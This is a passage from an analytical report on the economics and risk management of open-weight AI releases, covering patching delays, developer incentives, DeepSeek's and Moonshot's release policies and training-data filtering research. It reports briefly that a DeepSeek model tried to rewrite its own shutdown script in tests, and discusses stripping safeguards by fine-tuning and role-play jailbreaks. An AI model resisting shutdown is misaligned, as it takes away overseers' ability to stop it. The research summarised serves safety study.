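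If open models reliably caught up after four to seven months, and defenders needed five months on average as in Commey's baseline, roughly 57% to 77% of defenders would be ready in time. This is only a rough guide, because the time an adversary needs to find a substitute can differ from the gap between release dates. Some adversaries will get into a hosted model sooner, and others will need months to set up an open one. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

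The gap could also widen again. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The security company Irregular found that Kimi K3 could solve long hacking exercises of a kind that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025, but the strongest hosted models still had a clear lead on the hardest exercises.

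A study by the telecoms company Verizon found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32, according to CyberScoop. That is well under four months, but it is little reassurance if most of the important flaws stay open. Verizon (2026) notes that the data come from 2025, before the latest AI models.

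Before anyone can install a patch, someone also has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it and write the fix. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, is the best test so far of how long this takes. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

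Anthropic said it was still early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures showing that the company had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes and another 2,096 flaws that had been reported but not confirmed as fixed. By then, the shorter end of AISI's estimate had passed.

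The 202 fixes were less than 1% of the models' findings, but this makes the result look worse than it is. Most of the findings were still waiting for a person to check them, and some will turn out to be wrong or duplicated. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after finding many duplicates. The count of fixes may also leave out patches that maintainers made without announcing them.

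Outsiders have had trouble judging Project Glasswing. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was withholding details and expecting people to trust it. Anthropic withheld them on the grounds that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It has since published a ledger of coded records that people can later check for alterations.

Companies moved much faster on their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of another Anthropic security tool, which used a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said these firms were faster because they were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The same difference in incentives left OpenSSL neglected before Heartbleed. A head start of a few months may be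 enough for a browser company but far too short for volunteers who maintain widely used libraries, unless someone pays them to fix flaws during that time.

### Why a uniform charge on release would be wrong

Suppose q is 1 for every group and that, for each unit of capability, defenders prevent $100 million of harm, sophisticated adversaries cause $60 million and opportunists cause $20 million. With Commey's one-year gains, release would prevent about $49.7 million of harm and cause $43.2 million, so outsiders would gain $6.5 million. If opportunists caused $30 million per unit instead, because there were more of them or their aims were more harmful, outsiders would lose $3.5 million from release of the same model.

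Economists often recommend charging for a negative externality, as with a tax on pollution. But a fixed charge for publishing weights would treat every release as equally harmful. Take a charge of $5 million and two models, with all amounts in millions of dollars:

| | Developer's profit | Benefit to others | Harm to others | Total for society | With a charge of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small medical model | 3 | 20 | 2 | +21 | The developer doesn't release it |
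| Model with strong hacking ability | 30 | 5 | 60 | −25 | The developer pays and releases it |

The charge stops the release that would have helped people but allows the one that harms them. Raising it to $35 million would stop the harmful release, but also many more helpful ones. It would also give developers no reason to add safeguards, since they would pay the same either way.

A better charge would depend on what the model adds to what people can already do, how well its safeguards work and how ready defenders are. It could be zero for many models, and for some a subsidy would make more sense. The right charge for a single model may also differ by type of harm, since the same release could help maintainers repair software and help someone make a virus for which no vaccine exists. It may also change within months if defenders patch faster or a rival publishes a similar model.

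## How does one developer's release affect what the others do?

A fraudster who can choose among several equally capable open-weight models has no reason to struggle with a well-protected one. If nine developers pay the full cost of good safeguards and the tenth doesn't, people like the bookkeeper are no safer. This is Varian's weakest-link case, except that the careless developer mostly endangers strangers rather than itself.

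### Similar models, different safeguards

Attackers can choose among several open-weight models. Thinking Machines, a company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with five other open-weight models. The table shows their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well a model repairs real software, and on FORTRESS, which tests how well it resists requests written to trick it into giving dangerous help.

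| Model | Developer | Repairing software | Resisting dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 70.7% | 77.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.AI | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 80.2% | 65.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 76.8% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 80.6% | 36.0% |

Five of the six models score within four points of each other on a software repair test, but their resistance to dangerous requests varies widely. Someone whose request Inkling refuses could try DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores slightly higher on the test and is less than half as likely to resist.

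These scores are relevant mainly to casual misuse, because determined wrongdoers can remove a model's refusals. All six models scored above 98% on another refusal test, StrongREJECT, so the differences between their scores here probably depend on how cleverly someone words a request.

Suppose fraudsters steal $50 million a year using ten equally capable models, and divide their use evenly among the models that have no safeguard. A safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and makes its model useless for fraud. Each developer bears 5% of the harm done with its own model.

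| Models without a safeguard | Harm done with each | What its developer bears | Would that developer pay for a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 million | $0.25 million | No |
| 5 | $10 million | $0.5 million | No |
| 2 | $25 million | $1.25 million | Yes |
| 1 | $50 million | $2.5 million | Yes |

The victims lose $50 million in every row. The first developer to add a safeguard would spend $1 million to save itself $0.25 million, and the fraudsters would move to the other nine models. But if eight developers added safeguards, the last two would follow out of self-interest and the fraud would stop. The industry could therefore be stable with every developer having a safeguard or with none having one.

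The last two developers follow only because they expect to be blamed. Investigators can rarely tell which model a fraudster used, so a developer might not be blamed even if it had the only unprotected model left. The other nine would then have spent $9 million a year for nothing.

Fraudsters do not know every model or switch instantly. Some will give up after the first refusal, so a safeguard in a well-known model probably prevents a little casual misuse even if a less protected model exists. But fraudsters can choose from every model ever published, so apart from deterring casual misuse, a safeguard in a new model protects people only from things that older, unprotected models can't do.

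### The most capable open model

For those newer abilities, the developer of the most capable open model matters most. Suppose, for simplicity, that each model's safeguard either works completely or doesn't work at all. What an attacker can do with open models is then

A = the highest capability of any open model without a working safeguard

If three unprotected models score 60, 70 and 80 for hacking ability, then A, the highest score available to attackers, is 80. If the developer of the middle model adds a perfect safeguard, A is still 80, because attackers can use the model that scores 80. If a fourth developer publishes an unprotected model that scores 90, A rises to 90 and attackers can do things they couldn't do before. If the fourth developer builds in a durable safeguard, A stays at 80.

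So a developer in the middle of the field may achieve nothing by being careful, but the leading developer alone decides whether attackers gain ten points. Its safeguard delays that gain only until someone else publishes an unprotected model that scores 90, perhaps eight months later.

The best model an attacker can use also depends on their hardware. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory even in compressed form, so a lone fraudster may be limited to much smaller models. The best small model sets A for that person, and its developer may have more influence on ordinary fraud than the developer of the most capable model overall.

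### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release can also happen when every developer cares about the public and is willing to hold a model back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagined a group in which any member can take some action alone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but they disagree about whether the action would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead if the most optimistic member approves of it, so it goes ahead too often, and adding members makes this worse.

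Releasing weights fits this description well, since one release is enough and nobody can undo it. Suppose ten developers have similar models whose release would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one releases. With five developers, the number in the comparison with Inkling, the chance of a release would be 41%. To bring the risk for ten developers back to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

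In practice, developers use many of the same tests, so their errors are not fully independent. If half of each developer's errors came from a flaw in a test they all relied on, the chance of at least one release would fall to about 45%. But whenever that test failed, all ten developers would make the same mistake.

Charging developers for harm wouldn't solve the unilateralist's curse by itself, because these ten developers already want to avoid harm. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that group members share their evidence before anyone acts, or agree to follow a group decision such as a vote. If the ten developers released only when at least six approved, the chance of a wrong release would be about 1 in 7,000. However, competitors might vote against each other's products for reasons unrelated to safety.

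A developer can also correct for the curse on its own, by asking why nobody else has released such a model. Suppose it initially thinks a release is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and its tests are right 90% of the time. After a good result, it should be 90% confident that the release is safe. If it learns that an equally careful rival tested a similar model and judged it too dangerous, its confidence should fall to 50%, and a second such rival should lower it to 10%. A rival's silence is much weaker evidence, because companies also keep model weights private to earn subscription fees.

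The same logic helps the public when a release would be beneficial. If each of ten developers, deciding independently, has a 30% chance of wrongly holding back, at least one will almost certainly go ahead. Having many independent developers therefore makes both beneficial and harmful releases likely.

### DeepSeek's policy for releasing weights

DeepSeek has adopted a policy of scrutinizing models most closely when they would lead the field. Its *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, published on 3 December 2026, covers both its hosted services and its open weights. The company says it will keep publishing weights and wants to manage the risks while preserving the benefits.

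The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks;
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Those protections depend on how people get the model, because the filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the weights. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek therefore tests the model again with those filters off before publishing the weights. A model already approved for hosting still needs separate approval for publication.

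A recent evaluation suggests that the provider's filters can make a large difference. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Concordia AI to assess a version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

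DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading hosted ones.

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The normal safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A "red-line" analysis, strict use of safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
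| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how close the model would come to it. DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each of the four areas, regardless of the model's overall ranking. A model that is mediocre at most things but unusually good at biology would therefore get the extra scrutiny for biology.

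DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that they come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that they can invite outside experts. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release, though both groups work for DeepSeek. If the committee thinks the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can delay the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

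DeepSeek will publish a model card with each release, summarising the test results and its reasons for going ahead. But its policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. If it released an L3 model, outsiders might be unable to check the margin that justified the decision.

The tiers are a sensible way to decide which models to examine most closely. An L1 model is weaker than one people can already download, so it shouldn't raise A, the most that attackers can do with open models, but an L2 or L3 model could.

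A model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 85 for hacking, when the best open model scores 80 and the best hosted one scores 95. That puts it in L2, so DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a less careful rival then publishes a model that scores 88, even a week later, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs neither. The threshold for L3 also rises whenever Anthropic, Google or OpenAI launches a stronger hosted model, even though those companies can still monitor their users.

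DeepSeek seems to have thought about this problem. 程 reports that the company's assessments must record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. This will help only if a high cumulative figure can stop the release of an L1 model, which otherwise faces no red-line analysis.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Inkling and a lighter version, Inkling-Small, were not among the most capable models in the world. The company therefore asked mainly whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

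Inkling's developer assessed the risks in three ways. Its staff tested the models on dangerous subjects such as biology and hacking, on a wide range of other misuse, and on harmful requests in text, images and sound in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release: Scale AI on general misuse, Handshake AI on the treatment of vulnerable users, FAR.AI on weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research on whether the model would scheme or commit sabotage. Finally, the company trained versions to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI had done before releasing gpt-oss.

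In Thinking Machines' own tests, Inkling performed much like other open-weight models, and the company concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing danger easier to exploit, for instance because it can handle images and sound or is easy to customise. This was sensible, because a model that is no more capable than its rivals can still make a capability available to people who couldn't use it before.

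DeepSeek's comparison is stricter in one way, because it includes hosted models. Inkling's assessment does not establish how much the model offers someone hosted providers would refuse.

Comparing a model with its competitors can also make a shared weakness look acceptable. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests when users disguise them as role-play or ask indirectly. The model card describes this as consistent with any open-weight model and advises businesses to add their own filters. That may well be accurate, but every developer could make the same comparison, and then none of them would have to fix the weakness.

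Thinking Machines calls its approach a framework and leaves some difficult questions open, including what evidence should allow or prevent a model's move from restricted access to open weights. It plans to publish more detailed criteria, but until it does, it is hard to say what result would have kept Inkling's weights private.

### Why small additions can become a large risk

The open models in these comparisons get stronger every year, so a model that would have added a great deal to what was openly available in 2025 might have added nothing in July 2026. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss in August 2025, the leading open models included DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Less than a year later, Inkling's model card listed DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

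The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned about the accumulation of small risks across releases. If ten releases each raised expected harm by 5% from its level just before, together they would raise it by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Twenty such releases would raise it by about 165%.

A regulator or an industry group could avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed starting point. If the limit were a 20% increase over the level at the start of the year, the first three releases would pass, with a combined increase of about 16%, and the fourth would fail because it would bring the total to about 22%. The fourth developer, which might be the most careful of the four, would reasonably complain that it had added no more than the others.

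Not every release adds 5%. If the first model gives attackers a new ability and the next nine offer the same ability with the same protections, the first accounts for nearly all the added risk. Risk accumulates when each model is slightly more capable, cheaper or easier to run than the last. Defences can also improve between releases. A fair measure would lower the baseline when banks or hospitals become better protected, but would not raise it merely because somebody published a more dangerous model.

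Defenders of open release reply, with good reason, that withholding something already available protects nobody. If ten comparable models are on Hugging Face, keeping an eleventh private won't stop fraudsters, but it will deprive honest users of whatever that model does better. A developer that holds back also loses users to less careful competitors, who may then have more influence over how people build AI.

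Some people defend a release by saying that it makes no difference because another developer will publish a similar model anyway. I think this argument is right when the other model is a true substitute, but wrong in many of the cases where people use it. Suppose two developers finish equally dangerous models in the same week, and each releases its own because it expects the other to publish. Together they cause harm that would have been avoided if both had waited, even though the marginal risk of each release is, strictly speaking, zero.

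A developer may also have set the baseline with its own earlier release. If DeepSeek has the strongest open model for hacking and its next one is slightly weaker at it, the new model counts as L1 because DeepSeek already released the stronger one.

Releases also help other developers build models. Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). This is a benefit of openness, since a new company didn't have to repeat earlier work. But Kimi K2.5 both helped make Inkling and raised the baseline for judging it, and an assessment of Kimi K2.5 alone would have missed both effects.

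### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot, one of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing its weights. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version that Moonshot trained without the measures to curb hacking. The published version therefore failed twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%.

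The reduction looks smaller compared with the progress since Moonshot's previous model, which scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The score would have risen by 57.5 points if Moonshot had not removed the data, and the model it released still scored 48 points higher than the previous one. Removing the data cut the improvement by about a sixth.

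The model seems to have kept most of its commercial value despite the filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. But Moonshot had to pay for the filtering, and security teams may prefer a model that is better at finding flaws. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The filtering also made the model less useful for that work.

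Whether outsiders gained depends on what else attackers can download. If another open model could already score 90% on the same test, Moonshot's restraint protected almost nobody. If K3.1 Pro was the best open model for hacking, its release still helped attackers, but less than an unrestricted version would have. A rival can end the protection at any time by publishing an unrestricted model of similar ability. If the missing skill would have helped criminals steal an extra $3 million a month, and such a rival appears after four months, Moonshot has saved outsiders $12 million.

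Moonshot said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." This is another relative standard. If the frontier includes hosted models, the standard allows Moonshot to publish more dangerous weights each time a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI makes a model that is better at hacking, as long as Moonshot's weights remain less capable than that model.

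Moonshot may have had motives besides concern for outsiders. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The proposal was still a draft, and it is uncertain how it would treat weights that anyone abroad can download. Still, Moonshot had an obvious reason to show that it was limiting these abilities, and the prospect of new rules may have raised its χ.

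### Will competitors hold back too?

DeepSeek announced its policy six weeks after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. In between, Z.AI published its framework with Concordia AI, and OpenAI said it had paused the training of some internal models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to 刘. The timing alone doesn't show whether the companies were encouraging each other or all reacting to the same rapid improvement in their models and the same public worry.

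Alibaba and Tencent seem to have disclosed less. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as the first in China specifically on a frontier developer's release of open weights. If that is right, neither Alibaba nor Tencent had published an equivalent policy for its own models by early December. (Z.AI's framework came out earlier, but it gives recommendations to open developers in general.) In the survey by Casper and colleagues, Alibaba was also among the developers whose reports mentioned no tests after hostile modification.

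Alibaba also has a lot to lose by holding back. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* credits the open release of Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models with getting Chinese technology used around the world. A company that releases a weaker model, or releases it later, risks losing those users to a competitor that doesn't hold back.

If developers care only about their own costs, their restraint will probably depend on what other developers do. In the example of the ten models, the last two developers added safeguards only because the other eight already had. The same developer, with the same values and budget, could be careless in one industry and careful in another. One developer's decision to hold back may therefore do some good even if it has no direct effect on attackers, because it brings the others closer to the point where they would follow.

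DeepSeek's tiers and Moonshot's stated aim depend on other companies in a less helpful way, because both are stricter for a model that would go beyond what exists and relax once another developer has gone further. If every leading developer followed such rules, none would have much reason to rush to release a dangerous capability first. But a single developer that didn't follow them could loosen the limits for all the others. 刘 also doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

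Governments could hold more developers to the same standard at once. Four of the five models in the comparison with Inkling are Chinese, and Tech Policy Press points out that the Chinese government could stop the country's companies from publishing weights. The government evidently did not consider releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Without a government to enforce it, conditional restraint works only if developers can see what their rivals are doing. They can see a release much more easily than a decision to hold back. Anyone can download K3.1 Pro and test it, but only Moonshot has the version that scored 90.5%. If DeepSeek's committee rejects a model next year, its competitors may never find out the model existed.

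## Which safety work still protects people after release, and who pays for it?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can still get some protection from safeguards built into the weights and from defences outside the model, such as a bank's checks on suspicious payments. Both cost money, and most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for them.

The difficulty of raising money for safety work depends on how contributions combine. Hirshleifer and Varian describe three cases. Inventing a durable safeguard is a best-shot problem, because one team's success can serve every developer. Each developer must then build the safeguard into its model, and wrongdoers can choose a model without it, so adoption is a weakest-link problem. Society's defences are closest to the total-effort case, since every repaired software library and every alert bank clerk helps a little.

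### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training data. Someone who wants to misuse the model must then train it on the missing subject, which is harder than extracting what it has already learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this idea by researchers mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and AISI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). The models had the same design, but some learned from a filtered version of the text.

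The filter first used a keyword search to pick out documents containing at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology, then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. More than 90% of documents never reached the language model, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. A stricter version skipped the language model and removed everything the search had picked out, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

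The researchers then asked the models about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models couldn't compare a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers imitated an attacker by training the models further on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards had been added after training. Further training on harmless text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models. This durability is useful because honest users often customise a model and publish the result.

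A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example in a scientific paper. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried. Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour, since models trained on less toxic text do not reliably become harder to misuse. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this did not convincingly improve on filtering alone.

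A safeguard that is ten times as durable as a weak one may still not be very durable. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data and skills could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, though nobody has measured how large an obstacle it is. The harmless dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise.

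Wrongdoers can also share the cost of breaking a safeguard. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's protections and publish the altered version for people who couldn't have done it themselves. If the work costs $50,000 and 1,000 people use the result, the cost is $50 per user. Breaking a safeguard is therefore a best-shot problem too, and a safeguard has to withstand the most capable attacker who is willing to publish the altered model.

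### What the newest methods add

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford tested a more precise filter that removes individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the overlapping subject of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

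A model can know very little about a subject and still learn it quickly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, published in November, again using medicine. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text each model later needed to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size.

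| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then removing knowledge after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training (DETER) | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

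DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training text. On medical questions, DETER also lost its lead over token filtering by the end of the longest test. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a different subject and measure of success.

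Maiwald and colleagues found less reason for optimism in specialised biological models, which developers usually publish openly. They trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded proteins from viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good with other proteins. Undoing the effect of the filtering took more computing as the models grew, but even for the largest model it cost only about $80 for someone who had relevant data.

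Developers can also try to remove specific knowledge from a finished model (unlearning) or train the model to resist later changes. Casper and colleagues found that these methods do much worse in outside tests than their inventors claim. The inventors often report that a safeguard survives thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the safeguards, the best methods last for several hundred training steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar figure.

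Another method could make safeguards cheaper for the developer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology or hacking, stays in separate parts. A single training run then produces versions with and without each kind of knowledge. The developer could publish the limited version and offer the full one to vetted defenders on its own servers. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, the method closely matched the effect of filtering.

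Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several concern the safeguards described here:

- whether filtering can remove the skill of attacking software without removing the skill of defending it;
- how to filter text in many languages, as well as images and video;
- whether a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text;
- how to stop a model from using dangerous information that it finds on the web;
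- how to test safeguards against every kind of modification, and do so for thousands of models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after filtering, which suggests that removing such abilities this way is hard. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers also found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They add that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

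The experiments in which filtering made a model much harder to retrain all used models with 6.9 billion parameters or fewer, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many. The evidence supports using filtering to make misuse harder, but it does not yet justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous without it.

### Who pays for inventing safeguards?

Public institutions and donors paid for much of this research. AISI supplied staff for *Deep Ignorance*, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated the processors that EleutherAI used to develop the filters. The attacks ran on Isambard, a British research computer. Glarou and Jaggi work at EPFL, a public university in Switzerland.

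Developers of hosted models also contribute. Rathi is affiliated with Anthropic, and the results are at least as useful to Anthropic's competitors that release their weights. The code for *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* is public, so any developer can use it.

Free riding on research does no harm once the research exists. If DeepSeek copies a filter that British taxpayers helped to fund, people in Britain are safer too. But if each possible funder waits for another, nobody will pay for the expensive next step, which is to train much larger models with and without the safeguard.

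Some of the work is fairly cheap. The filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At $4 an hour per chip, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is about $11,500. Training OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on the same kind of chip, or about $8.4 million at that price. If filtering added 1% to that, it would cost about $84,000.

Computing costs don't include salaries or the cost of mistakes. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Repeating the gpt-oss run would cost 100 times as much as the filtering.

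### Can open developers afford to adopt them?

Most developers of open-weight models could probably afford filtering. Losing useful abilities may cost them more than the filtering itself, particularly if customers want a model good at security work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that companies serious about openness must put as much effort into making models safe as into releasing them. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable safety tests.

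Z.AI later released GLM-5.3 more carefully. According to Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release like this takes more time and may lose the developer some early users, but it doesn't require inventing anything.

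Paying for new inventions is harder. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that Chinese developers have raised orders of magnitude less capital than American ones. They do have customers, and Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. But a company short of computing power must choose between serving customers, training its next model and running safety experiments.

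Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, thinks open weights also reduce what companies that sell hosted models can spend. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI development by discouraging investment at the frontier. Interconnects agrees with his reasoning, since free models force those companies to charge less, which leaves them smaller profits to reinvest and makes them worth less to investors. But it considers this good for society, because it spreads power more widely and gives people more time to deal with new dangers.

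Kristian Stout, writing for Truth on the Market, disputes Ball's claim that open weights will destroy the investment the frontier needs. Linux is free and does much of what Windows and macOS do, yet companies have built large businesses on it, including Android and cloud computing, because the money moved to other products. Stout adds that Ball can't also argue that the frontier is valuable, because if customers will pay extra for the best models, free ones pose little threat.

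Those two claims can both be true if a lead is valuable but short. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model that earns $200 million a month, after running costs, until an open model catches up. With a seven-month lead the company makes a profit of $400 million, but with a four-month lead it loses $200 million. Ball's argument depends on how fast open models catch up and how many customers then switch, and neither Ball's post nor Stout's reply settles either question.

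Linux is also a less reassuring example for safety than for investment, because the companies that profit from it have their own reasons to keep it secure. Even if Stout is right that the industry will have plenty of money, it may not spend much on preventing misuse.

### Defences that work whatever the model

A bank that spots a false invoice, or a laboratory supplier that checks who is ordering dangerous DNA, protects people from every model, including those that developers published years ago without safeguards, while a durable safeguard in one model protects them only from that model. Tse and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused with AI, and argue that the same model can be acceptable to release in a well-prepared society and too dangerous in another.

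Project Glasswing is a large attempt to strengthen software in this way. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic let these partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, use its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

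Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that $2.5 million of the cash went to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants and said the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, the company moved members into a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

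The model found some flaws that people had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

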